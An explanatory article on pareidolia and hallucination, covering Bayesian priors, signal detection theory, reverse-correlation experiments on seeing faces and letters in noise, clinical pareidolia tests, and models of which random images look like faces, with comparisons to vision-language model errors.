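# False structure in machine vision: how people and AI systems see patterns in noise, and how such errors are detected

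## What it means to see structure that is not there

False structure is an object, pattern or detail that a perceiver reports although the scene does not contain it. In 1994 Diana Duyser saw the Virgin Mary in a grilled cheese sandwich, a story retold in MIT CSAIL's *AI pareidolia* (2024). A vision model can report a face even when an image has no pattern at all. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed the model Qwen2-VL patches of a single flat colour, with a question that offered several kinds of face to choose from. The model labelled every patch "Human".

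Psychologists call Duyser's experience pareidolia, which means seeing a meaningful pattern, most often a face, in a random or ambiguous stimulus. Engineers mostly use the word hallucination, by which they mean realistic but false content in a system's output. In both cases, the perceiver adds something that is not in the image. Bayes' rule helps explain the role of expectation in this, and signal detection theory helps explain how uncertain evidence becomes a definite "yes".

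### Evidence and expectation

An image never quite settles what produced it. Cylinders of different curvature can cast exactly the same image on the retina from the right angles, to take an example from Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2011), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz concluded that vision has to close the gap with prior knowledge, without the viewer noticing, and called this "unconscious inference". Bayes' rule is the modern way to write the idea down:

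P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis, say "this image contains a face", and D is the data that reach the eye or the camera. P(H) is the prior, the probability of a face before anyone looks. P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these data if a face is there. P(D) is the probability of getting these data whether or not a face is there. The result, P(H|D), is the posterior, the probability of a face given these data.

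The share of a detector's reports that are correct depends heavily on the prior, which is how common targets are in the images it sees. Suppose a detector, human or machine, reports a target in 90% of the images that contain one and in 5% of the images that do not. If 1% of 10,000 images contain a target, it finds 90 of the 100 real targets but also reports a target in 495 of the 9,900 empty images, so only about 15% of its 585 reports are correct. If half of the 10,000 images contain a target, it makes 4,500 correct reports and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its reports are correct.

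The detector is the same in both cases, and each report multiplies the odds of a target by 18 (90% divided by 5%). Only the starting odds differ, at 1 to 99 for the first set of images and 1 to 1 for the second. A system that attached "95% sure" to every report would be well calibrated on the second set, because its stated confidence would match how often it was right, but very badly calibrated on the first. Low starting odds are realistic for much important work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

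When an image carries no information, the data are equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, so P(D|H) equals P(D) and the posterior equals the prior. If the detector reported a target in 5% of both full and empty images, the multiplier would be 1, and a 1% chance of a target would stay at 1%. Seriès and Seitz write in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (2013) that without sensory input the posterior "will collapse to the prior distribution". They review experiments in which volunteers, after many trials with dots that mostly moved in two directions, sometimes reported dots on a blank screen, mostly moving in those same directions. A more ordinary case is the eye's blind spot, which has no light receptors. People don't see a hole there because the brain fills the gap with what it has learned to expect, according to *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory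 Filling-In at the Blind Spot* (2025). Qwen2-VL still answered "Human" when Chen and colleagues asked it their question with no image attached.

A prior can cause these errors without being a defect. Kersten and colleagues describe an ideal observer, a theoretical perceiver that makes the best possible use of its evidence, and note that even this observer will sometimes "see" illusions. It chooses the most probable interpretation, which is sometimes wrong. A perceiver that never saw false structure would have to ignore what it knows about the world, and would do worse on average.

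The word "prior" can be mistaken for a claim about mechanism. For people, Bayes' rule describes what perception achieves, and Seriès and Seitz acknowledge that little is known about how neurons might implement it. For a neural network, the prior is whatever expectation it has acquired from its training data, and the network does not necessarily multiply a prior by a likelihood.

### From evidence to a "yes"

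The calculation with Bayes' rule took the detector's 90% and 5% as given. Signal detection theory explains where such numbers come from. Radar researchers developed it in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon adopted it (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*). On each trial, the observer has some amount of internal evidence for a target. This amount varies from trial to trial because the world and the observer are both noisy. Its values form one bell curve for empty images and another, further to the right, for images with a target. The curves usually overlap. The observer sets a criterion and answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds it.

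That gives four outcomes. A "yes" is a hit if the target is there and a false alarm (or false positive) if it is not. A "no" is a miss if the target is there and a correct rejection if it is not. From the rates of hits and false alarms one can work out two separate properties of the observer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves, and c is the position of the criterion. A positive c means a strict observer who leans towards "no", and a negative c means a lenient one. For the detector above, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. The detector therefore has good sensitivity and is slightly strict.

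Anderson uses an invented example to show why sensitivity and criterion should be kept separate. A spiritualist and a skeptic listen to clips of radio noise, half of which contain a faint voice. The spiritualist detects 92% of the voices and the skeptic only 58%, but the spiritualist also reports a voice in 48% of the empty clips, against 9% for the skeptic. Their sensitivities are nearly the same, at 1.46 for the spiritualist and 1.54 for the skeptic. They differ mainly in criterion, −0.68 against 0.57, which means the spiritualist is more willing to report a voice.

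When the observer sees only noise, with no targets, every "yes" is a false alarm. Apart from accidental responses, these false alarms can arise in two ways. The criterion may be so low that ordinary noise exceeds it, or the noise may happen to resemble what the observer is looking for. In the second case, the evidence is how well the image fits a template, an internal pattern that the observer compares with the input, and some random images fit better than others by chance. In both cases the explanation lies with the observer, because the image contains no target.

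Researchers can distinguish a general tendency to say "yes" from a response to the noise itself by checking whether false alarms depend on the image. Weilnhammer, Murai and Whitney (2024), in *Dynamic predictive templates in perception*, asked 22 volunteers to look for faint, nearly vertical stripes in white noise (every pixel random and independent of its neighbours). False alarms were more common on images that by chance contained more nearly vertical structure, so a general tendency to say "yes" cannot fully explain them. They were also more common just after a trial with clearly visible stripes, so expectation contributed too. Finding these effects required comparing false alarms across images and preceding trials, because the total count would not have shown either one.

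### Why fewer false alarms can mean more misses

Requiring more evidence before reporting a target reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more targets. The same criterion applies to both curves, so moving it to the right leaves less of both the noise curve and the target curve beyond it. The table shows the results for the same detector, with d′ fixed at 2.93, as its criterion becomes stricter. The last column assumes that 1% of images contain a target.

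| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Miss rate | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 73% | 27% | 42% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 36% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 57% | 81% |

The reports become much more trustworthy, but by the bottom row the detector misses more than half of the targets. Yet the bottom row is close to the criterion that minimises total errors. With targets in 1% of images, an observer trying to minimise errors should say "yes" only when the evidence is at least 99 times more probable with a target than without one. This connects the two theories, because the observer should use the prior to set the criterion. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a gun, the criterion has to be lowered, which produces more false alarms.

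People shift their criterion in this way even when no one wants them to. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target dropped from 50% to 1%. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports the same pattern in baggage screening, where hits and false alarms both fall as targets become rarer.

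Only better sensitivity lowers both kinds of error at once, because it moves the curves apart. So when a developer announces fewer false alarms, the miss rate is needed to judge whether sensitivity improved. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes a similar point about people who tire during a long watch. They could detect less because their criterion has become stricter or because they have lost sensitivity. Only the false alarms distinguish these explanations, since they fall in the first case and rise in the second.

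### What the systems take in and put out

A neural network classifier takes an image as a grid of pixel values and gives a score to each category on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "traffic light". The category with the highest score becomes the label. The list often has no entry for "none of these", so the network assigns a listed category even to an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the images it learned from.

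An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. The list can be empty. Whoever deploys the detector chooses the score below which it discards a box. This cut-off is what signal detection theory calls a criterion.

A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers called features, and mixes information between the patches over many layers. In the models studied by Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, a 448 by 448 pixel image becomes a grid of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 patches. The output is a set of features for every patch, usually with one more set for the whole image. A further component has to turn these features into an answer, such as a label, a box or a sentence.

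A vision-language model (VLM) takes in both images and text. CLIP, a widely used VLM, scores how well an image matches each of several captions, and the best match serves as the label. Generative models such as Qwen2-VL take an image and a question and generate a text answer. Vision transformers and VLMs overlap as categories, since a vision transformer often supplies the image features inside a VLM.

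### Labels, descriptions and reconstructed images

Because these outputs are so different, "seeing something that is not there" can mean quite different errors. A false label is a wrong entry from a fixed list, like "Human" for a flat patch of colour. Signal detection theory fits this error better than the others, provided the experimenter can measure the false-alarm rate on control images, which are versions of an image without the relevant evidence.

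A false description is harder to score because it is free text, and one sentence can mix true and false claims. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hallucinations from mirages. A model hallucinates when it adds unsupported detail to an otherwise valid task, such as an extra object in its description of a real photograph. A mirage is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. In the paper's example, a skin photograph fails to upload and the model suggests a melanoma anyway. More cautious wording about the lesion would not fix that answer, because the model should have reported that the photograph was missing.

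In medical imaging, the output can be a picture. An MRI scanner collects measurements, and software solves an inverse problem to reconstruct the image from them. Where the measurements are incomplete, the software fills the gaps using its prior, which can add false details. The software gives no "yes" response that could be counted when it adds a false detail, and the detail can look like ordinary anatomy to the doctor who reads the scan. In this field, "hallucination" also includes the opposite error, in which the software erases real structure.

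### The same word for different mechanisms

The shared vocabulary is weak evidence that all of this is one phenomenon. Lin and colleagues use "pareidolia" for smooth patterns that appear in the internal features of vision transformers when the input is white noise. Those features don't correspond to a face or anything else. They chose the word by analogy, and they state that their finding differs in kind from human face pareidolia.

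Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Chen and colleagues tested two generative models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, on pictures of objects in which people see faces, mostly animal or cartoon faces. Both models labelled somewhat more than half of the objects "Human". When a patch of the average colour replaced each object, LLaVA-1.5's rate fell to zero and Qwen2-VL's rose to 100%. LLaVA-1.5's answers had therefore depended on something in the pictures, whereas the question alone was enough to make Qwen2-VL answer "Human".

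If a person and a model share a mechanism, the same changes to an image should at least shift their responses in the same direction. An easier test is whether both detect a face in the same picture, and face detectors fail it. RetinaFace, a standard detector, returned a face for only about 1% of the regions where human annotators had marked one.

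## How people see faces and letters in visual noise

Reverse correlation is a method for finding out which dots lead a person to report a face in random noise. The experimenter shows the person thousands of images of pure noise, asks whether each contains a face, and works backwards from the answers to the pattern the person was looking for. Physiologists use the same method to find out which patterns a nerve cell responds to, recording the cell's activity instead of a person's answers.

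### How reverse correlation works

Take the letter S as the target. The experimenter makes each image by setting every pixel to black or white at random, and tells the observer that half of the images contain an S. None of them does. By chance, though, some images have a few more dark pixels than usual along the path an S would follow. An observer who compares each image with an internal template will answer "yes" to these images slightly more often. Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, write this model as an equation:

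answer = sign(image · template + noise)

The dot means multiplying each image pixel by the matching template pixel and adding up the products. The total is high when the image resembles the template. The noise term stands for the observer's variability from trial to trial. The observer answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative.

To estimate the template, the experimenter averages all the images that got a "yes", averages all the images that got a "no", and subtracts:

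estimated template = average "yes" image − average "no" image

A pixel that didn't influence the answers is dark about equally often in both sets, so it comes out neutral grey, while a pixel on the path of the S comes out darker. Researchers call the resulting picture a classification image. An observer who pressed "yes" at random would produce a classification image with no pattern, however often they pressed.

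The method needs many trials because each pixel has only a tiny influence on the answer. Suppose a pixel is dark in 51% of the "yes" images and 49% of the "no" images. If 20,000 images split evenly between the two answers, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.7 percentage points, so the real difference of 2 points stands out. With 480 images, chance typically produces a difference of about 4.6 points, which hides the real difference.

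### An S, a smile and a face

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, ran this experiment with the letter S. Each observer judged 20,000 noise images of 50 by 50 pixels, and the analysis recovered an S from every observer's answers. In a second experiment, observers looked for a smile in noise on a face with no mouth, and the analysis recovered a smile. The observers "firmly believed" they had seen the letter and the smile.

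Smith, Gosselin and Schyns (2012), in *Measuring internal representations from behavioral and brain data*, extended the method to whole faces with 10,500 noise images, and the resulting classification images had facial features. Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, explain that a face in pure noise has to be crude because real facial features are clusters of pixels that vary together, and such clusters almost never form when every pixel is independent. A person would need an impossible number of trials before the noise happened to contain a realistic eye.

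Each participant must complete thousands of trials, so these studies are small. Roop and colleagues note that they usually have fewer than five participants, which makes it hard to say whether the results hold for anyone else. Laying the noise over a blurred face cuts the number of trials to several hundred, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, but part of the resulting face then comes from the experimenter's image. Roop and colleagues instead assume that a template consists of a small number of simple wave patterns, and discard the weak ones as noise. This gave better pictures from fewer trials, both in simulations and on data from the 2012 face study.

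Another remedy is to spread the work over many people. Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, had 699 students judge the same 480 images of randomly placed dark blobs. The students first practised on real faces or letters mixed with noise, then saw only noise, unaware of the change. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the students, mostly for reporting almost no targets or doing badly in the practice. The rest reported a face in 39% of the noise images and a letter in 38%.

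The letter experiment produced a classification image with dark patches at the centre, where the practice letters had been. The face experiment produced only scattered dark patches with no obvious structure. When Rieth and colleagues repeated the face experiment with an oval outline on every image, dark regions appeared roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth of a face would be. They suggest that without the oval, people had found faces all over the image, so averaging blurred them, and that the oval fixed their position. Alternatively, each student may have expected faces in a different place. The data are consistent with both explanations.

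A classification image shows that a person's answers depended on the noise, and how, but it is easily mistaken for a direct picture of what the person had in mind. The subtraction treats each pixel separately, so it misses any rule about combinations, such as "two dark spots at the same height". *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (2015) argues that matching against a template cannot fully account for even simple detection, and its experiments kept a copy of the target on the screen to encourage matching. Researchers also usually blur the images to make them legible, which assumes that the template contained no fine detail.

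### How expectation changes false alarms

The students in Rieth's experiment were told to report a target about half the time, so some of their false alarms may have come from the instructions. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested the effect of such information directly. They showed 74 people short animations of moving white dots. In half of the animations, 12 dots marked the joints of a walking person, and in the other half the same 12 dots were scattered across the screen. Another 24 to 192 moving dots served as noise. The researchers told one group that 75% of the animations contained a walker and the other group that 25% did.

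The group that expected more walkers had a more lenient criterion at every noise level. The gap between the groups was largest in the heaviest noise, at 0.53 on the scale of c (an effect size of 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 in the lightest noise). Both groups became stricter as noise increased, meaning they needed more evidence to report a walker.

Signal detection theory predicts a gap that widens in this way. For an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion is

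c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the proportion of displays with a target and ln is the natural logarithm. For someone who believes the 25% figure this gives 1.10/d′, and for someone who believes the 75% figure it gives −1.10/d′. The gap should therefore be 1.1 when d′ is 2, and 2.2 when d′ falls to 1. People moved in the predicted direction, but not nearly as far.

The criterion alone cannot show that expectation changed perception, which is how Szymanek and colleagues interpret their result. If expecting a walker made every display look a little more like one, both bell curves would move to the right by the same amount. Hits and false alarms would both rise, d′ would stay the same, and c would fall. The same would happen if people saw no difference but became readier to say "yes". One exploratory result suggests a change in answering, because the instructions had no detectable effect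 on the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study before the halfway point. A change in what they saw should have been harder to switch off than a change in how they answered, although the guessers may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured.

### Seeing a face or only saying "yes"

Classification images rule out the sceptical explanation that people press "yes" at random to please the experimenter. But they don't show that people really saw faces, because someone who saw no face and just picked the images that looked most like one would produce the same classification image.

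In *Seeing Jesus in toast*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2014) showed people images of pure noise and led them to believe that half contained faces or, in another part of the experiment, letters. Participants reported faces in 34% of the images and letters in 38%. The researchers used brain imaging to study the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to most other things. On the right side of the brain, its response was specific to reports of faces. Activity on the left rose for both faces and letters, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*. Liu and colleagues suggest that regions at the front of the brain prime the face area to respond to weak signals as if they were a face.

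Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, tried to build on this work but could not reproduce it at the group level. Their nine participants reported faces in 23.5% of the noise images on average. Analyzed individually, four participants had highly significant activity in the core face areas on both sides of the brain, while the other five had none, even at a very lax statistical threshold. How often a person reported faces did not predict whether they had this activity. Months later, the researchers reached three of the five who lacked it. Two said they had seen no faces and had pressed the button because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

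Nine people is a small sample, and two recollections after several months are weak evidence. But a simple false-alarm rate would not have distinguished these two people from those who had seen something. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend questioning every participant afterwards and computing classification images where possible. Their own study had only 480 images per person, too few for useful classification images.

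Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, looked for a trait that might explain why some people report faces in noise much more often than others. In one earlier experiment, the rates had ranged from 8% to more than 50%. Among Salge and colleagues' 42 participants, those with more vivid mental imagery tended to report more faces (rank correlation 0.32). The relationship weakened when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and told them to report a face only if they thought they had really seen one. Suggestion therefore seems to have contributed to the first result, although the researchers conclude from further checks that response bias cannot explain all of it.

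### Faces in ordinary objects

Pictures of objects avoid some of these problems, because most viewers see the face in a face-like plug socket or pepper without any instruction. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) collected 32 photographs of such objects, 32 matching photographs of the same kinds of object in which people see no face, and 32 photographs of human faces. Raters scored how easily they could see a face on a scale from 0 to 10. The illusory faces averaged 6.3 and the matched objects 0.7.

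Participants in the scanner judged whether each picture was tilted to the left or right. Because they did not have to look for faces, an eagerness to say "face" could not have affected the results. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, showed that activity in two face-selective regions distinguished illusory faces from matched objects, while activity in nearby regions for objects and scenes did not.

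Wardle and colleagues timed the brain's response to illusory faces using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active brain cells. They trained a classifier to use these signals to distinguish illusory faces, real faces and matched objects, then tested it on pictures it had not seen. Its success at separating illusory faces from matched objects peaked about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, at the same time as for real faces. Real faces also produced a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, which was missing for illusory faces. By around 250 milliseconds, the brain's response to an illusory face resembled its response to any other object.

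This early peak fits a fast face detector that allows false alarms in order to miss few faces. The alternative is that people study an ambiguous picture and gradually interpret parts of it as eyes and a mouth. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* (2024) tests the two accounts further. If illusory faces depended on careful interpretation, people should need to look straight at them. The paper instead reports an advantage in peripheral vision, which favours the fast detector.

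A fast response to a face-like object may come from its parts rather than their face-like layout. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) reports recordings from eight macaques that viewed pictures of such objects, some with their four quarters shuffled to keep the parts but break up the layout. The parts drove face-responsive cells more than the layout did. Round shapes and dark spots might therefore account for some of the early signal in people too. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear how far face-like objects and real faces engage the same neural basis.

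An object that looks like a face shares real structure with a face, but pure noise contains far less to detect. Expectation and the wish to give the right answer can therefore have more influence on what people report seeing in noise, so a fast detector for face-like objects may not explain those reports.

### The noise pareidolia test

Doctors use pareidolia to assess people with dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease in which visual hallucinations are common. *No common factor for illusory percepts* (Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work showing that these patients report more illusory objects than healthy people do, both in scenes and in black-and-white noise. The noise pareidolia test, developed at Tohoku University in Japan, measures this tendency. In the procedure described in *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's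 disease*, the patient sees 40 black-and-white noise images for up to a minute each, and eight of them contain a real face. The score is the number of images without a face in which the patient reports one, and a single such report is enough to count as pareidolia.

If a patient says that something looks like a face, the examiner asks whether a face is actually there or the pattern only resembles one. The response counts only if the patient says a face is there. The test therefore addresses the problem that Zimmermann and colleagues ran into and excludes the ordinary experience of noticing a face-like cloud.

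Scores from the test are not comparable with false-alarm rates from the laboratory. Healthy volunteers in the study by Liu and colleagues reported faces in a third of the noise images, which would put nearly all of them in the pareidolia group under the clinical rule. But they had been led to expect a face half the time, saw different images from those in the test, and did not have to say whether they believed the face was real.

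### Do strong priors explain hallucinations?

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. According to the strong-prior account, hallucinations occur when the brain gives too much weight to its expectations and too little to sensory input. Seeing faces in noise would be a mild case of the same imbalance, so people prone to one should also be prone to the other.

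In *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals*, Stuke, Kress and colleagues (2021) asked 39 people from the general population to judge 100 noisy images, 40 of which contained a face, and to fill in questionnaires about unusual perceptions and beliefs. The researchers used each person's judgments of the images to estimate their prior for faces and their sensitivity. The prior correlated with proneness to hallucinations (r = 0.50) and to delusions (r = 0.46), but sensitivity did not correlate significantly with either.

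How much this supports the account depends on what the estimated prior measures. In the model, the odds of answering "face" are the prior odds multiplied by a fixed number if the image contains a face, and divided by the same number if it does not. With the average values from the study, a person answers "face" to about 68% of the images with a face and 21% of those without. Raising the prior by one standard deviation raises these figures to 79% and 32%. A more lenient criterion would have the same effect, so the estimated prior measures a person's readiness to answer "face", whatever the reason.

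In a second task, Stuke and colleagues showed a face to one eye while a flickering pattern shown to the other eye kept it out of awareness. Participants indicated where the face was as soon as they could see it. They took 3.4 seconds to see faces that looked directly at them and 4.1 seconds to see faces that looked away. This difference was larger in people more prone to hallucinations (r = 0.43), but the link with delusions was inconclusive. Participants knew that a face would appear, so a tendency to say "yes" could not have produced the correlation.

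Excess internal noise is a rival explanation. If the evidence inside the observer fluctuates more, it will exceed the criterion more often when nothing is there, which raises false alarms, and real targets will be harder to tell from noise, which lowers sensitivity. A strong prior should instead raise hits and false alarms together. In *You Don't See What I See* (2016), certain traits of schizotypy, a personality dimension related to schizophrenia, were associated with more false alarms and lower sensitivity, as expected from excess internal noise.

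Evidence from patients also gives the strong-prior account little support. Romagnano, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia*, showed face-like pictures of objects to 22 men with schizophrenia and 22 men without it. The patients reported a face in 51% of the upright pictures, compared with 63% for the other men. Their sensitivity was lower (0.31 against 0.93), but their criterion was no different. The 11 patients who had reported hallucinations saw about as many faces as the other 11, though those hallucinations were all auditory and nearly all the patients had paranoid schizophrenia. Another study, with 50 patients, found more pareidolia than in healthy people, while one with 10 found less. Some of the disagreement may come from the pictures. Seeing a face in an object that resembles one means detecting real structure, and a person could be worse at that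 while still making more false alarms in noise.

Lhotka and colleagues tested whether one general tendency to trust expectation over the senses underlies pareidolia, hallucinations, delusions and the way people see ambiguous figures. If it does, people who score high on one measure should score high on the others. The study gave 82 healthy adults two pareidolia tasks, questionnaires on hallucinations and delusions, and four figures that flip between two interpretations, such as the drawing that can be seen as a vase or two faces. People who saw more illusory objects also tended to have more delusion-like ideas. Neither measure was related to how people experienced the flipping figures, so no common factor accounted for all the illusions.

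The broader theory can explain this result if different levels of the brain have separate priors, which is the interpretation Lhotka and colleagues favour. They describe a prominent version in which delusions begin with sensory priors that are too weak, while hallucinations come from predictions that are too strong. Allowing separate priors makes the theory harder to test, because either a strong or a weak prior can be made to fit it unless researchers specify in advance which level they are measuring.

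## Which random images look like faces

Whether people report a face in noise depends on both the image and their expectations. A blank wall has nothing that could pass for an eye, and the fine detail in television static breaks up any face-like arrangement. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) presents two simple mathematical models of this effect. Both predict that illusory faces will be most common in images of medium complexity.

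### Matching a face template by chance

The Gaussian model treats a random image as a sum of fixed patterns called modes. A mode might be a wave of light and dark stripes with a certain width and direction. Wide stripes form the coarse layout, and narrow stripes form the fine detail. The strength of each mode, y, is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ.

The detector has a template of a face built from the same modes, with a target strength a for each one. It always accepts a mode whose strength is exactly a, and the chance of acceptance falls along a bell curve as y moves away from a. The width of that curve, γ, is the detector's tolerance. To find how often random images pass on one mode, take every possible strength, multiply its probability by the chance that the detector accepts it, and add up the results. Because both curves are bell-shaped, the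 sum has a simple form:

P = γ / √(σ² + γ²) × exp(−a² / (2(σ² + γ²)))

*Seeing Faces in Things* gives this formula with a different constant in front, which makes it a probability density, but the peak is in the same place.

Increasing the variance of the mode, σ², has two opposite effects. The exponential part grows, because random strengths reach the target more easily. The fraction in front shrinks, because the strengths spread over a wider range and each particular value becomes rarer. To find where these effects balance, write v for σ² + γ². The logarithm of P is a constant minus ½ ln v minus a²/(2v), and its slope is zero when v = a². The chance of a match is therefore highest when

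σ² + γ² = a²

Suppose the target strength is 2 and the tolerance is 1. Acceptance is then most likely at a variance of 3, where the detector accepts the mode in 30% of images. With no variation it accepts the mode in 14%, and with a variance of 100 it does so in 10%. If the tolerance is larger than the target strength, the two effects never balance, so any variation lowers the chance of acceptance.

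An image counts as a face only if every mode matches. The modes are independent in the model, so their probabilities multiply. Even if each of ten modes had a 30% chance of matching, all ten would match in only about 1 image in 150,000.

The peak in complexity comes from the template, which has large target strengths for coarse modes and small ones for fine modes, as many natural images do. An image with only the coarsest modes cannot reach several of the large targets, so adding modes helps. Once the targets are close to zero, more modes only add detail that the face lacks. With a tolerance of 1 and a target near zero, a mode with a variance of 3 passes about half the time, whereas the detector would nearly always accept the image if that mode were absent.

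Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that treating the modes as independent makes the model underestimate how often faces appear. In a real scene, coarse and fine patterns tend to occur together. A dark round hole has a coarse blob and a sharp edge in the same place, so if the coarse part matches an eye, the fine part is more likely to match too.

### Eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right places

The feature model checks for a left eye, a right eye, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region, rather than comparing the image with a single template, which is a crude account of how people detect faces. Features of each kind land in the image independently and at random, with an average of λ per region, so the number in a region follows a Poisson distribution. A region therefore contains exactly one feature of a given kind with probability λe^(−λ) and none with probability e^(−λ).

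The left-eye region passes if it contains exactly one left eye and no right eye, nose or mouth. The chance of this is

λe^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = λe^(−4λ)

All four regions have to pass, so

P(face) = (λe^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

The logarithm of this probability is 4 ln λ − 16λ. Its slope, 4/λ − 16, is zero at λ = 0.25, where the probability peaks at (1/256) × e^(−4), or about 7 in 100,000. At that rate, each region contains one feature of any kind on average. If λ falls to 0.05, the probability drops to about 3 in a million, because features are usually missing. If λ rises to 1, it drops to about 1 in 10 million, because the regions usually contain features that don't belong there.

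These numbers are not estimates of how often people see faces. The features of real objects are not independent. A car, for example, has two headlights at the same height, with a grille between and below them. The formula also covers only one position and size of face. If the detector could try 1,000 separate positions, the chance of at least one match at the peak would be about 7%. And people accept a face with no nose, which the model rejects.

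### Counting faces in noise

To test the prediction, Hamilton and colleagues made noise images by generating random wave patterns and weakening the finer ones with a filter. A wider filter lets through more fine detail. Fourteen people each viewed 90 images three times, with ten images at each of nine filter widths. They counted the human or animal faces in each image, from zero to "nine or more". The researchers told them there were no correct answers.

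People reported the most faces at a filter width of 16, with fewer in both smoother and finer noise. The peak was at or near this width for every participant, including those who reported few faces overall. Two groups of seven saw different sets of images and gave similar results, so the peak is unlikely to come from a few images that happened to look like faces. People still spent time searching the finest noise, so they had not given up on it. The eye's difficulty with very fine detail could also explain why they reported fewer faces there. To test this, two more people viewed the images at half the size, which changes how fine the detail appears. Their results followed a similar pattern, but two people are too few to rule out this explanation.

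Face detectors also found the most faces in images of medium complexity. Hamilton and colleagues showed 5,000 noise images to detectors they had trained further, partly on illusory faces, and counted every detection with a confidence above 10%. The much older Viola-Jones detector, which looks for simple patterns of light and dark rectangles, also found the most faces at medium complexity.

The experiment supports the general prediction better than it supports either model. Almost any account of face detection would predict few faces in a nearly blank image or in very fine static. The researchers adjusted the Gaussian model to fit the human results, so a good fit is weak evidence that people match templates in this way.

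Work on inkblots had already suggested that people see fewer shapes when there is too much fine detail. Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing shapes in seemingly random spatial patterns*, measured the fractal dimension of the five black blots in the Rorschach test. Fractal dimension describes how much fine structure an outline has, from 1 for a smooth line to almost 2 for one so jagged that it nearly fills the area around it. The blots ranged from 1.11 to 1.23, and in records from more than 1,000 people, those with lower dimensions prompted a wider variety of answers. Five blots are a small sample, so the researchers also showed 24 computer-generated patterns to 23 students, who again reported the most shapes at low dimensions. Many clouds have a dimension of about 1.3, which may help explain why people so often see things in them.

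*Processing visual ambiguity in fractal patterns* (Bellemare-Pepin, Harel and colleagues, 2022) found that highly creative people reported pareidolia across a broader range of fractal dimensions than less creative people did.

Complexity may matter much less when people have enough time to look. Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026), in *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, gave 81 people five minutes with each of three photographs and one white-noise image. They asked participants to let their imagination run free and draw everything they saw apart from the objects in the photographs. The median was nine things per image, with no significant difference between white noise and photographs. But participants may have been inventing pictures more than seeing them, because they were told to use their imagination for five minutes, and the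 time needed to draw may have limited everyone to a similar number.

### The Faces in Things dataset

Noise experiments provide little evidence about the faces people notice in everyday objects. Hamilton and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 5,000 pictures of such faces, called Faces in Things. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web, for phrases such as "pareidolia", "accidental faces" and "looks like a face". The search produced about 20,000 candidates, according to MIT CSAIL. Hamilton's mother, a retired banker, did all the labelling, and the researchers checked the results and removed pictures of real human or animal faces.

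The annotator drew a box around each illusory face and answered questions about it, including how hard it was to spot, what emotion it showed and what it most resembled. About 69% of the faces were easy to spot. A quarter looked human, 21% looked like animals and another 21% like cartoons. Hamilton and colleagues warn that these judgments are one person's view.

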